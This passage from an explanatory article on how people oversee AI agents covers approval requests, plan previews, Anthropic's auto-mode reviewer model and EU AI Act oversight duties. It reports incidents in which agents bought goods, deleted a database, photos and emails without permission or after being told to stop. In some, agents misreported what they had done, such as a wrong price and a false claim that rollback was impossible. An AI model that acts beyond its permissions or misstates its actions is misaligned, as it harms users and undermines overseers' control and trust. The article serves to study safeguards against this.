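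Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone don't have this effect. The claim about stakes is well supported. The claim about irreversibility and visibility is less certain, because the study classed both the email and the submission check as irreversible. A simpler difference between the two tasks is that the agent sent the email itself but only gave advice in the submission check. The researchers accept that the tasks differed in several ways and that a new experiment would have to separate these differences.

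The email also got the lowest rating for success, so poorer work may explain part of the drop in trust. It probably doesn't explain why students wanted to give approval first, since all 20 commented that OpenClaw had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview.

### Regretting a good result

Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning dissatisfaction with an act the person would not have authorised, even when the result was good. One student thought sending an unchecked email was risky but added that OpenClaw "did a good job with the information provided". Another admitted telling it to send the email but still expected it to pause first.

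Delegation regret differs from two older complaints about automation: losing trust when a machine gets something wrong, and being surprised when it's unclear what the machine did or why. The students knew what OpenClaw had done and mostly thought the work was adequate.

The users had asked the agent to write and send an email to the professor, so it is a little odd to say that they hadn't authorised it. But they hadn't seen the text. A draft on the screen would have let them change the wording before it was sent, which a later explanation of the agent's choice of words could not do.

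The students also disliked side effects they hadn't been told about. In the scheduling task, OpenClaw saved a file as well as replying in the chat, and eight of the 20 said this surprised them. The file was harmless and easy to delete, so a one-line notice would probably have been enough.

The evidence for delegation regret as a general pattern is still limited. The researchers found it in written comments and did not measure it on a separate scale. All participants did the tasks in the same order, with the email second. The version of OpenClaw in the study sent email without showing it to them first, so they were partly reacting to one product's design.

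All 20 participants were computer science undergraduates. They had all used ChatGPT, and 12 had used agents, usually only a few times. Pochampally and colleagues expect people with less technical knowledge to want confirmation at least as much as the students did. That may be right, but laypeople could also differ in what they notice. The students worked beside a window listing the agent's file operations, which they could presumably read. Someone who can't read such a list might not find the extra file, and so would have nothing to regret, until it caused a problem. The study also can't show whether a layperson would spot an error in a preview.

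The researchers propose permissions by type of action, much like those on a phone, so that an agent would always ask before sending email but never before searching files. They also propose previews, a running list of files the agent has touched, and a clear visual difference between advice and action. They haven't tested any of these, and they warn that users faced with too many settings may allow everything or forbid everything.

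### Does reading the plan first help?

An agent could avoid some unwanted actions by showing its whole plan at the start. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. Their average age was about 32, and most reported some experience with language models. They used a simulated assistant, built on the language model GPT-3.5, for six everyday tasks.

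The researchers divided participants into four groups. One could edit the plan before the agent started. Another could approve, comment on or replace each action as it came up. A third could do both, and the last could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome, and earned a small bonus for good plans and correct results.

The table's third and fourth columns describe the group that could do neither, and the last column describes the group that could do both.

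| Task | Experts' rating of the plan, out of 5 | People who trusted the plan | Correct results, no involvement | Correct results, full involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | 2 | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card debt | 3 | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Set and change alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Book return flights | 5 | 87% | 98% | 90% |
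| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% | 22% |

People's trust in a plan hardly varied with how well it worked. They trusted the currency plan, which never worked, about as often as the flight plan, which nearly always did. Editing plans and checking actions made no significant difference overall to whether people's trust was justified.

The fault in the currency plan was hard to see. The plan put both exchanges in a single step, but the agent turned each step into exactly one action, so it made only one exchange. A tutorial had explained this rule, but the plan would have looked correct to anyone who had forgotten it. A layperson using a real agent would probably never have heard of the rule.

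The measure of trust is also somewhat harsh. He and colleagues counted trust in a plan as justified only if experts gave it full marks. By that standard, people were wrong to trust the credit card plan, which worked 78% of the time, and right to trust the plan for Japan, which almost always failed. People's trust in the execution is better evidence. In the two groups that couldn't edit the currency plan, every result was wrong, but slightly more than half of the participants trusted the execution to be correct.

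User involvement helped with some tasks and harmed others. People who could edit plans improved the faulty currency plan a little but made several good plans worse. When they edited the alarm plan and the agent then worked alone, correct results fell from 95% to 75%. Checking the agent's actions significantly improved results on the Japan trip task, where the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, but more than three quarters of those trips were still wrong. Averaged over all six tasks, the four groups got between 47% and 56% of results right, with no significant difference between them.

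Even when it began with a top-rated plan, the agent failed in 235 of 717 attempts. In nearly half of these failures it chose the right action but filled in a detail wrongly, and in most of the others it produced no valid action. Rosa could approve a plan to "write to the landlord" without seeing the address the agent will use.

Taking part made the work more demanding and left people less confident. That may have been healthy, since the people who took no part were the most confident but were right no more often. One participant found the plans "far, far too detailed". Another said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

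GPT-3.5 was already old when the experiment appeared, and current agents make far fewer mistakes on tasks like these. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often a plan will be wrong now, but they are more useful for understanding how people read one. Participants with more experience of language models or digital assistants trusted the agent more and saw less risk in using it, which gives some support to Pochampally's expectation that laypeople will be warier. But experience with such assistants was also associated with slightly worse judgement about when to trust the execution (r = −0.195, p = 0.002).

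### Finding flaws in finished work

Participants in He's study could compare the agent's work with a short request, but someone who asks an agent to analyse data may have nothing to compare the results with. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave eight analyses of a television company's sales to ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development. These people used marketing data at work but had no professional experience of programming or data science. A language model had written and run the code, and participants read a plain-language account of its methods and results.

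The researchers made the job easier than it would be in an office. They checked that each account matched the code, warned participants at every task that the AI often made mistakes, asked them to list the flaws, and offered a $6 bonus, on top of $8 in pay, to the three who did best. Participants still caught no flaw consistently, and every participant missed some that could have led to a bad business decision.

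In one task, the AI had to work out how sales would change with prices between $800 and $1,200, but it tried only $1,000. Half of the participants noticed this. Most participants missed that an explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored the season, although they would normally expect sales to rise around holidays. They found errors on the page more easily than omissions. This is a serious weakness if a person's only evidence is an account of what the agent did, because the person has to think of the missing step without help.

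Virk and Liu then tried two improvements with 18 other people. They divided each account into clear steps, and for half of the tasks they also listed two alternatives to each step. With clear steps alone, eight of nine people noticed the missing prices, but only four of nine did when they also saw alternatives. The clear steps had no comparable effect on how many people noticed any other flaw. On some other tasks, people found more flaws when they saw alternatives, though often not the flaws that the alternatives pointed to. The groups were too small to show which format is better. Several participants didn't want to study methods at all and asked for graphs and recommendations.

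Precise detail can also make an explanation harder to understand. Schott, Hienert and Kern (2026), in *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, watched seven people aged 24 to 71 choose a laptop with help from a chatbot. A button labelled "Why this ranking?" showed the exact penalties the software had used to rank the laptops. This explanation was the most serious usability problem in the study. One person couldn't see why a price had a penalty of 34%, and was confused when laptops lost points for storage, which nobody had asked about. The explanation accurately reflected how the software ranked the laptops, but its numbers were meaningful mainly to the people who had built it. Participants still rated the chatbot highly.

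### What an approval request explains

An approval request is also a kind of explanation, given at the last moment when it can still affect what happens, and some requests explain more than others. The evidence on how people use these requests comes mostly from Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and runs programs. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent's manual setting makes it stop before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

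For a programmer, the command itself may be explanation enough. `rm -r photos/2019` is short, exact and easy to read for anyone who knows the notation. Rosa would need something like "Delete the folder of 2019 photographs. There is no other copy." The second sentence matters most, but the agent can't get it from the command and has to look for a backup to find out.

People accept nearly all of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported an acceptance rate of 93% in March and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported a rate of 97%.

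A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if three commands in a hundred are bad, a user who refuses exactly those three also approves 97%. So Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who believed they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through the session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

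Anthropic used this experiment to justify a change to its own product, and the testers were not risking their own files. People who got through 50 requests may also have been quicker to click from the start. But the testers were paid to do a coding job, and there is little reason to think laypeople would read commands more carefully.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them but only 3% of its requests to approve single actions. Another usage study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), suggests a reason. In about 400,000 sessions, people made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Users are therefore likely to have an opinion about a plan, but they have already left the choice of commands to the agent.

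This is compatible with the finding by He that people trust faulty plans. A user can reject a plan because they want something else, without having found a mistake in it. Plans therefore seem to be a good place for people to say what they want, but less reliable for catching errors.

### When another model does the approving

Many users had already stopped approving each action. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned approval requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of sessions began with requests off. In August 2026 the company made "auto mode" the standard setting for most individual and small-team users of Claude Code, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. In this mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's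 own environment. The agent then tries another way or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row, manual approval resumes.

This model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved and let through only six that they had refused. It is better than a tired person at catching obvious dangers. It still missed 116 commands, which in auto mode would have run without anyone reviewing them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

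Fewer requests could also make each one more informative. If a filter handles the harmless requests, the ones that still reach the user signal something unusual, and the agent has room to explain what it is.

But a safety check may not prevent delegation regret. The reviewing model also checks that an action fits what the user asked for. An email to a professor fits if the user asked for one, so the check might let it through without a preview. The student objected that they might have wanted to change the wording, which a filter for dangerous actions cannot detect. With auto mode, laypeople also need to learn that a model is approving actions for them, and which kinds of action it will never approve.

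### What changes with experience

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a February 2026 Anthropic study. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from checking every action to stepping in when something seems wrong. On complex tasks, the agent paused to ask a question more often than people interrupted it.

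The two changes are connected, because someone who approves every step can refuse one, and so has less need to interrupt. The figures also compare different people. Those who reach hundreds of sessions liked the agent enough to stay, and may have been more trusting or more skilled from the start. The figures don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. To interrupt well, a user has to recognise that something is unusual, which is difficult in a field they don't know.

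Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions used Claude to rate each user's expertise in the task at hand. The agent took about five actions per request from a novice and about 12 per request from an expert. Sessions with novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, while other users did so 5% to 7% of the time.

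A background in software mattered much less. People in other occupations reached verified success in 26% of their sessions, compared with 30% for people in software jobs. An accountant who can state exactly which rules a spreadsheet must follow counts as an expert in that task, even without knowing any programming. This suggests that people will get better results from an agent in a field they know than in one that is new to them.

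The results may overstate the value of expertise. A model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and a user may look more expert when the session goes smoothly. A success can also count as "verified" because the user confirmed that the work was good. Virk and Liu's marketers sometimes said they were satisfied with seriously flawed analyses, so some of the successes may be mistakes that nobody has found.

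### Less interaction, more explanation?

Agents reduce how often a person has to give input, and their developers usually present this as the benefit. In *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, Jang and Sundar (2026) argue that people who give less input need more explanation to keep control. This is a position paper, so they support their proposal with reasoning rather than an experiment. They distinguish three types of explanation, which Rosa's request can illustrate.

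**Action-process explanations** cover what the agent does, in what order and why. Jang and Sundar want the user to see a version of this before the work starts, so they can correct a misunderstanding while that is still easy. They would also label the AI's role at each step. Rosa would then know to check the source when a step is labelled as gathering information, and the wording when it is labelled as drafting.

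**Uncertainty explanations** cover what the agent assumed or couldn't establish, for example, "Your contacts include two landlords. I used the newer entry." An agent can't foresee every uncertainty, so it should mostly give these explanations during or after the work. Jang and Sundar add that the user must be able to act on the explanations. They criticise ChatGPT's agent mode because people can pause it or take over the browser but can't give it a new instruction while it works.

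**Coordination explanations** matter when several agents share a job. Suppose one finds the landlord's address, another writes the email and a third checks it, and all three rely on the same old contact list. Their agreement then doesn't show that the address is right. Rosa would learn this from the explanation. Without it, she may feel reassured because the agents agree or because a specialist handled each part.

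Coordination explanations are the most original part of the proposal, because users have almost no other way to discover that several agents share a source. It is unknown whether people would understand them. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at a large technology company who build and use such multi-agent systems at work. Some wanted to see the agents' inner workings to find faults. For ordinary users, they recommended short summaries and a clear statement of what the system can't do. These are builders' opinions about users, but they agree with what happened when Schott's participants saw the laptop penalties.

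The main problem with adding more explanation is that people may not read it. Jang and Sundar concede that ChatGPT's agent mode shows so many small steps that reviewing them becomes a burden and may discourage oversight. In Anthropic's data, a single request led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. None of these studies measured how much of a long trace people read, but the testers' falling refusal rate and the complaints about over-detailed plans both suggest that people soon stop paying close attention. Bansal's experiments with AI advice found that explanations can also make wrong answers more convincing when people only skim them.

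Jang and Sundar's remedy is to let users choose which explanations they see and when. This might make people feel more in control, but the operators Tatasciore studied did no better when they could choose the level of transparency. Laypeople would also struggle to choose well, because they would have to know in advance which kind of mistake the agent is likely to make.

It seems better for the designer to make most of that choice. Rosa may need to see only two of a hundred steps before they happen: the email to the landlord and, if the agent decides to hire a plumber itself, the payment. The agent also needs to tell her that it found two addresses. The other steps can go into a record she can open if nobody comes to fix the boiler.

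## Four incidents in which agents bought or deleted things without permission

Deciding which steps an agent should show users before acting is useful only if the agent then stops at those steps. In four incidents from 2025 and 2026, an agent bought or deleted something even though its user had told it to wait or its maker had promised it would ask. The users were a technology columnist, the founder of a business community, a venture capitalist and an AI safety researcher. None was a complete beginner, and all had a public audience, which helps explain why their accounts reached the news.

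### A dozen eggs for $31.43

In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a professional consumer technology reviewer, was trying out Operator, an OpenAI agent that works in its own web browser. He was new to Operator. He gave it his address and asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered", he writes in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025).

Fowler had asked Operator only to search for eggs. Operator needed his logins to search grocery delivery services, and he didn't think about the credit cards saved in those accounts. It found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then switched to Instacart. Fowler walked away from the computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. The eggs cost $13.19, and a tip and several fees brought the total to $31.43.

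Operator bought the eggs without asking for permission. It reported the purchase on its own screen afterwards but gave too low a total, $19.68, probably because the checkout page hid some of the fees. The eggs arrived, and Fowler mentions no refund.

In its launch announcement, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI had said that Operator should ask for approval before submitting an order. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and that it would introduce stricter confirmation requirements. According to AARP, an organisation for older Americans, OpenAI makes a similar promise about ChatGPT's later agent mode and acknowledges that risks remain.

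If Operator had asked "Buy these eggs for $31.43?", Fowler would have said no, and nobody needs technical knowledge to answer that question. He had already caught Operator making another mistake. It offered him an internet plan for $13 a month, and because he was paying $68, he checked the browser window and saw that the plan cost $13 less than his current one. He would also have refused the eggs if Operator had shown him the wrong total of $19.68, because he didn't want to buy anything. But someone who did want eggs might have approved the purchase based on a price that was more than $11 too low.

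### A database deleted during a freeze

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. Fortune (2025) calls him a software engineer, but TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* introduces him as a venture capital investor, and SaaStr's own account asks whether building software with an AI agent is ready for use "without a developer". He evidently knew the software business well and relied on an agent for the programming. In July 2025, he had spent nine days using Replit, a service whose agent builds apps from requests in ordinary language.

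Lemkin had delegated nearly all the work on a commercial app to an agent. He then declared a freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without permission. SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had a standing instruction to show all proposed changes first. It deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies, without showing him anything, and he found out afterwards.

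Replit might have prevented the loss by telling Lemkin two things before he started. The test and live versions of his app shared one database, a possibility SaaStr admits it had never considered. His freeze was also only a request in a chat that nothing in the software enforced. Lemkin could certainly have understood both facts, and so could most people if they were worded as plainly as "Anything the agent does while testing can also change your customers' data."

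The agent then told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier state, was impossible. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that the rollback worked when he tried it. Replit had already explained in its quick-start guide that rollbacks cover database changes, as The Stack points out.

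Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company announced separate databases for testing and live use, better rollbacks, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads live data through a read-only copy. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that they would enforce a freeze. Lemkin had tried another freeze on 20 July, and the agent broke it within seconds.

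### Fifteen years of photographs

In February 2026, Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to tidy his wife's desktop. Cowork, an Anthropic agent then weeks old, works on files in folders the user lets it access. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* calls Davidov a developer, while other reports describe him as a venture capitalist. dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files* reports that his fund had replaced analysts with AI agents, so he was used to delegating to such systems.

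The agent asked permission to delete temporary Office files, and Davidov agreed. It later admitted that it had made a mistake. A script had run a delete command on the family's photo folder, which the agent had taken for a separate, empty folder. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* puts the loss at more than 15,000 photos.

The command bypassed the Trash. iCloud, Apple's online storage, had already synced the changes, and the computer had no Time Machine backup. Apple's support staff pointed Davidov to an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he used it to recover the files.

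The approval request seems to have described the Office files correctly, but the photos disappeared in a different step. If the agent had asked about that step too, its question might have been "Remove an empty folder?", and almost anyone would have said yes. The useful message would have been "This folder contains 15,000 files, and they won't go to the Trash." Davidov could have understood that in seconds. A program that counts the files before deleting them could produce this message without the model having to explain its reasoning.

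Anthropic's launch announcement, *Cowork* (2026), had promised that Claude would ask before any significant action, but also warned that Claude could delete files if instructed to and might misinterpret instructions. The company's current guide, *Use Claude Cowork safely*, states that Cowork always asks before permanently deleting files, and recommends backups and a dedicated working folder. It tells users to watch for unexpected patterns rather than expect to validate every command. That advice would not have helped Davidov, because a single mistaken command leaves no pattern. The guide also holds users responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf.

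### An inbox and an ignored order to stop

Summer Yue, by far the most expert of the four users, is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. She had tried the OpenClaw agent on a test inbox for weeks before connecting it to her real one in February 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to".

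AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports her explanation that the agent lost the instruction to wait during context compaction. In compaction, the software replaces earlier text with a shorter summary during a long job, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Her real inbox was larger than the test one, so weeks of trouble-free testing had probably never triggered the fault.

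Yue saw the deletions from her phone and twice ordered the agent to stop, using different words each time. It continued until she ran to the computer hosting it and shut down its processes. She later called the episode a "rookie mistake", according to Goldman (2026) in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*.

Reports of the damage differ. TechBriefly (2026) reports more than 200 deleted emails, Goldman reports an entire deleted inbox, and LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports hundreds of emails "deleted and archived". Archived messages still exist, so part of the loss may have been easy to reverse, but it is unclear whether Yue recovered the deleted ones. The database entry lists no response from OpenClaw's developers.

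A warning such as "Your instruction to wait is no longer in my notes" would have been clear to Yue and to most laypeople. But software can report a missing instruction only if it has stored a copy somewhere else, and in that case it could enforce the instruction. Once the deletions began, Yue understood what was happening but had no way to stop it from where she was.

### What 695 incidents add

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, looked for patterns in a much larger set of failures. They searched 3,754 records from two public repositories of AI incidents for the names of agent products, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot". They kept 695 incidents after removing duplicates and cases with no real agent, no actual failure, or no breakdown between an agent and a person.

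The researchers checked the search by sampling 280 of the records it had left out, and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed roughly 230 relevant records in all, although the 23 fitted the existing categories.

They coded 453 incidents as low autonomy, where a person took part in each contribution the agent made, and 242 as high autonomy, where the agent led while the person delegated, approved or observed. They derived 12 types of failure from the incidents, and one incident could count under several. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents and agreed well (Cohen's κ was between 0.74 and 0.93 for the types and 0.95 for autonomy, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

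Five of the types bear directly on what people can see and understand:

| Type of failure | Low | High | How its form changes with more autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited visibility: the user can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 19 | 19 | From one hidden action to a whole job done in the background |
| Boundary violation: the agent does more than the user delegated | 170 | 91 | From an unwanted change in a picture to an unwanted purchase |
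| Undetected failure: nobody notices an error before it has effects | 114 | 38 | From a mistake in a finished report to one that carries into later steps |
| No timely intervention: the failure is visible, but too late to stop | 6 | 54 | From a false news alert to a deletion that takes seconds |
| No effective repair: nobody can undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 | From a false claim that keeps returning to files that are gone |

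These counts include only reported incidents, so they don't measure how often agents fail. Journalists favour severe and surprising cases, and if someone without a public following loses 200 emails, the loss probably won't appear in any database. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products.

All 12 types occur at both levels of autonomy. Wang and colleagues concede that this is partly a result of their method, since they built the categories from a collection of mostly low-autonomy cases. They also argue that lowering autonomy changes how an agent fails rather than whether it fails. The data can't establish that, because they don't include the number of tasks that went well. Still, how an agent fails can matter a great deal. The researchers point out that an agent that could only report would have given Fowler a list of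 eggs instead of buying them.

Their criticism of approval steps is more convincing, and the four incidents support it. Operator skipped its approval step, and Cowork asked about one deletion but not the one that mattered. Wang and colleagues also warn against trusting a system because of a long run without trouble, such as Yue's weeks of testing or the months of Autopilot use before the Tesla crash at Williston.

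### Would a better explanation have been enough?

An explanation is one of four possible remedies, along with narrower permissions, a working stop control, and reversible actions. The table gives a judgement of what each would have done, since nobody can rerun the incidents.

| Incident | Explanation beforehand | Narrower permissions | Working stop control | Reversible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
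| Eggs | Enough, if Operator had waited for an answer | Enough: no access to saved cards | Too late | Would have helped: time to cancel the order |
| Database | Probably enough: test and live data were shared | Enough: read-only access to live data | Too late | Saved the data |
| Photographs | Enough only if a program had checked the folder | Enough: access only to a folder without the photos | Too late | Saved the photos |
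| Inbox | Unlikely to help | Enough: permission to read but not delete | Would have limited the loss | May have limited the loss |

Narrower permissions are the only remedy that would probably have prevented the harm in all four cases. They work even when the model misunderstands its instructions and the user isn't watching. Wang and colleagues explain that an agent weighs a rule typed into a chat against other requests, but it can't take an action that its permissions block.

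But someone has to set the permissions correctly, which can be hard even for specialists. At PocketOS, a software company, a coding agent used an access key issued for managing web domains. The key also allowed much more, and the agent deleted the company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Fowler similarly gave his agent more access than he realised when he logged in. A layperson therefore needs to know what a permission includes, in words like "This login also lets the agent spend money." Safe defaults would spare them from working that out.

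Narrow permissions also make an agent less useful. An agent that can't delete email can't clear a mailbox, though it could move unwanted messages to a folder for the owner to empty. This keeps most of the convenience and lets the owner undo mistakes.

A stop control would have made a clear difference only for Yue, because the others found out only after the agent had finished. At PocketOS, no button would have been quick enough. How much a stop control helps depends on how fast the agent works and how long a person takes to notice and react. Suppose an agent deletes two emails a second, and its owner needs 30 seconds to notice and another 60 to reach the computer. The agent would delete 180 emails in that time. If the owner could stop it from a phone within five seconds of noticing, it would delete 70.

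Yue's orders failed partly because she had to give them through the chat. A reliable stop control has to act directly on the software that runs the agent, without relying on the model's response. The user also has to know where the control is before the job starts, because the agent can keep deleting emails while they look for it.

Both confirmed recoveries, Lemkin's and Davidov's, were possible because the agent's action could be undone. The ability to undo an action is especially valuable for laypeople because no one has to foresee the mistake or catch it in progress. But the means of undoing it must exist before the agent acts. In another of Wang's cases, Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition while clearing a project's temporary files. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

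While testing what it could do with a gym's booking system, one agent removed another member from a waiting list. When asked to undo this, it reported that it couldn't restore the person's place. That member had never used the agent, so they would not have seen any explanation or approval request shown to the user.

Users also need to know the limits of undoing an agent's actions. Davidov had 30 days to recover the photos, and if he had first looked for them in April, they would probably have been gone. A rollback can discard good work done since the last saved version, so Replit's confirmation screen lists what a rollback will affect before the user agrees.

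Alongside these other remedies, explanation works best before the job, when a person can choose the permissions and learn how to undo mistakes, and at an approval request that actually makes the agent wait. The students who wanted to see OpenClaw's email before it was sent were asking for this kind of approval request. During a fast deletion, even a perfect account of what the agent is doing comes too late to help.

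### Can an agent explain its own failure?

After deleting Lemkin's database, Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked" when its queries returned nothing, and called its conduct a catastrophic failure. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* notes that the agent admitted this when Lemkin pressed it, and that he also asked it to rate the severity of its actions out of 100.

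Such a confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, even if it sounds candid. A language model writes its answer from the text it has been given, which by then may include an angry user's accusations. A person in that position might plausibly write "I panicked." The reason given may not be the real one, as with Rosenfeld and Richardson's justifications.

The confession also overstated the damage, since the agent claimed to have destroyed data that Lemkin could still recover. An agent's account can therefore be wrong even when it makes the agent look worse. News reports called the false claim part of a cover-up, while Masad attributed it to the agent's lack of access to the right internal documents. That could explain the wrong answer about rollbacks, but not the invented data and reports Lemkin had complained about earlier.

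The PocketOS agent also wrote a confession: "I violated every principle I was given". That sentence contains no information about the access key, which the company most needed to change.

Cowork's account was better because it named the command and the folder, and Davidov could check that the folder was gone. The explanation that the agent had mistaken the folder for an empty one is plausible but harder to check. A record of the script's commands might show whether the agent had looked inside. Operator correctly reported the purchase but got the price wrong, as Fowler's card statement showed.

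People can usually check what an agent did against a log, a receipt or the files themselves, but it is much harder to check why the agent did it. Someone who has just lost something most urgently needs to know whether they can get it back, and a wrong answer can do further damage. SaaStr writes that the agent's false claim nearly prevented the recovery of its data. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim instead of relying on it.

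A layperson may not know enough to challenge it. They need a way to recover what they lost without going through the agent, such as a visible "Restore" button or a support line. Davidov got his photographs back by calling Apple.

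## What European law requires to be explained to laypeople

Fowler, Lemkin, Davidov and Yue all chose to use an agent, but software also makes decisions about people who have delegated nothing to it. Suppose a bank's software turns down a loan application from Lena, who may not know that the software exists, and Tomas, who works at the bank, supervises it. EU law requires that Tomas get the information he needs to oversee the system, and it gives Lena the right to ask for an explanation of the decision.

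Lena has no role in the software's work and doesn't share its goal, so she isn't its teammate. The refusal may be her first contact with the software. The owner of a mail agent can learn beforehand how it usually behaves, but Lena needs an explanation of one decision that has already gone against her.

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, addresses both Tomas's and Lena's situations. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, mostly addresses Lena's.

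### What an overseer has to understand

The AI Act's oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Many systems are high-risk because people use them in areas listed in the Act's Annex III. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Other high-risk systems are parts of regulated products such as medical devices. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it (here, the bank) the deployer.

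*Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended text, requires the provider to supply instructions for use. These must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. They must also help the deployer interpret the output. So the bank might learn that the software is less accurate for people who have recently moved to the country. But the instructions only have to be comprehensible to the bank, which has lawyers and technical staff, and the article does not require anyone to give Lena written information.

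Tomas comes in with the European Commission's *Article 14*. The provider has to deliver the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something is wrong
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
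- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- step in, or stop it with a button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last two items are powers, and information is of little use without them, as Summer Yue found.

The item on automation bias is the weakest of the five. It requires only awareness, and in the experiment on uninhabited vehicles, reminders to check carefully didn't make people more accurate. A bank could show Tomas a slide about automation bias once a year and claim to have dealt with it. But Article 14 also requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them "effectively", which could mean more than a slide. For example, the bank might mix some known bad recommendations into Tomas's work and count how many he catches.

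When a system identifies someone from a distance by their face or other bodily features, the Act requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

### How much training the law assumes

Articles 13 and 14 apply to providers. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. So Tomas should have training in the system by the time he starts, and in that sense he shouldn't be a layperson. The article doesn't specify how much training is enough, but a briefing as short as the one in the drone simulation would hardly count.

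A weaker duty covers staff who work with any AI system, high-risk or not. Until July 2026, employers had to ensure that such staff were sufficiently "AI literate". The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, replaced this with a duty to take measures that support their AI literacy. Employers no longer have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers reasoned that a strict duty didn't suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular.

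The same amendment postponed Articles 13, 14 and 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Annex III areas, such as lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The lawmakers blamed late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

Even then, many systems will be exempt for a while. If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once somebody significantly changes its design. Selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same model. A bank could therefore buy lending software in 2029 and have no duties to Tomas under these articles, if the design dates from before December 2027. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

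### The agent at home

These rules don't help Rosa, who asked an agent to write to her landlord. The Act's definition of a deployer, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity, and the 2026 amendment didn't change that. Writing to a landlord also isn't a high-risk use, so the agent's provider doesn't have to give Rosa the instructions or the stop button that Tomas would get. Consumer law may protect her in other ways.

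This changes if Rosa runs a café and buys software to rank job applicants. Employment is on the list, so she becomes a deployer and has to find a competent, trained person to oversee the ranking. In a small café, that person is probably Rosa herself. She knows no more about AI than she did at home, but the law treats her differently because her mistakes now affect the applicants.

It is a sensible reason to regulate the café first, but it leaves out a lot of harm to outsiders. The gym member who lost a waiting-list place to someone else's agent was also an outsider, but booking a gym class isn't a high-risk use.

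### The right not to be left to a machine

Lena's older rights come from the GDPR. Article 22, as it stood in February 2025, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The law's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

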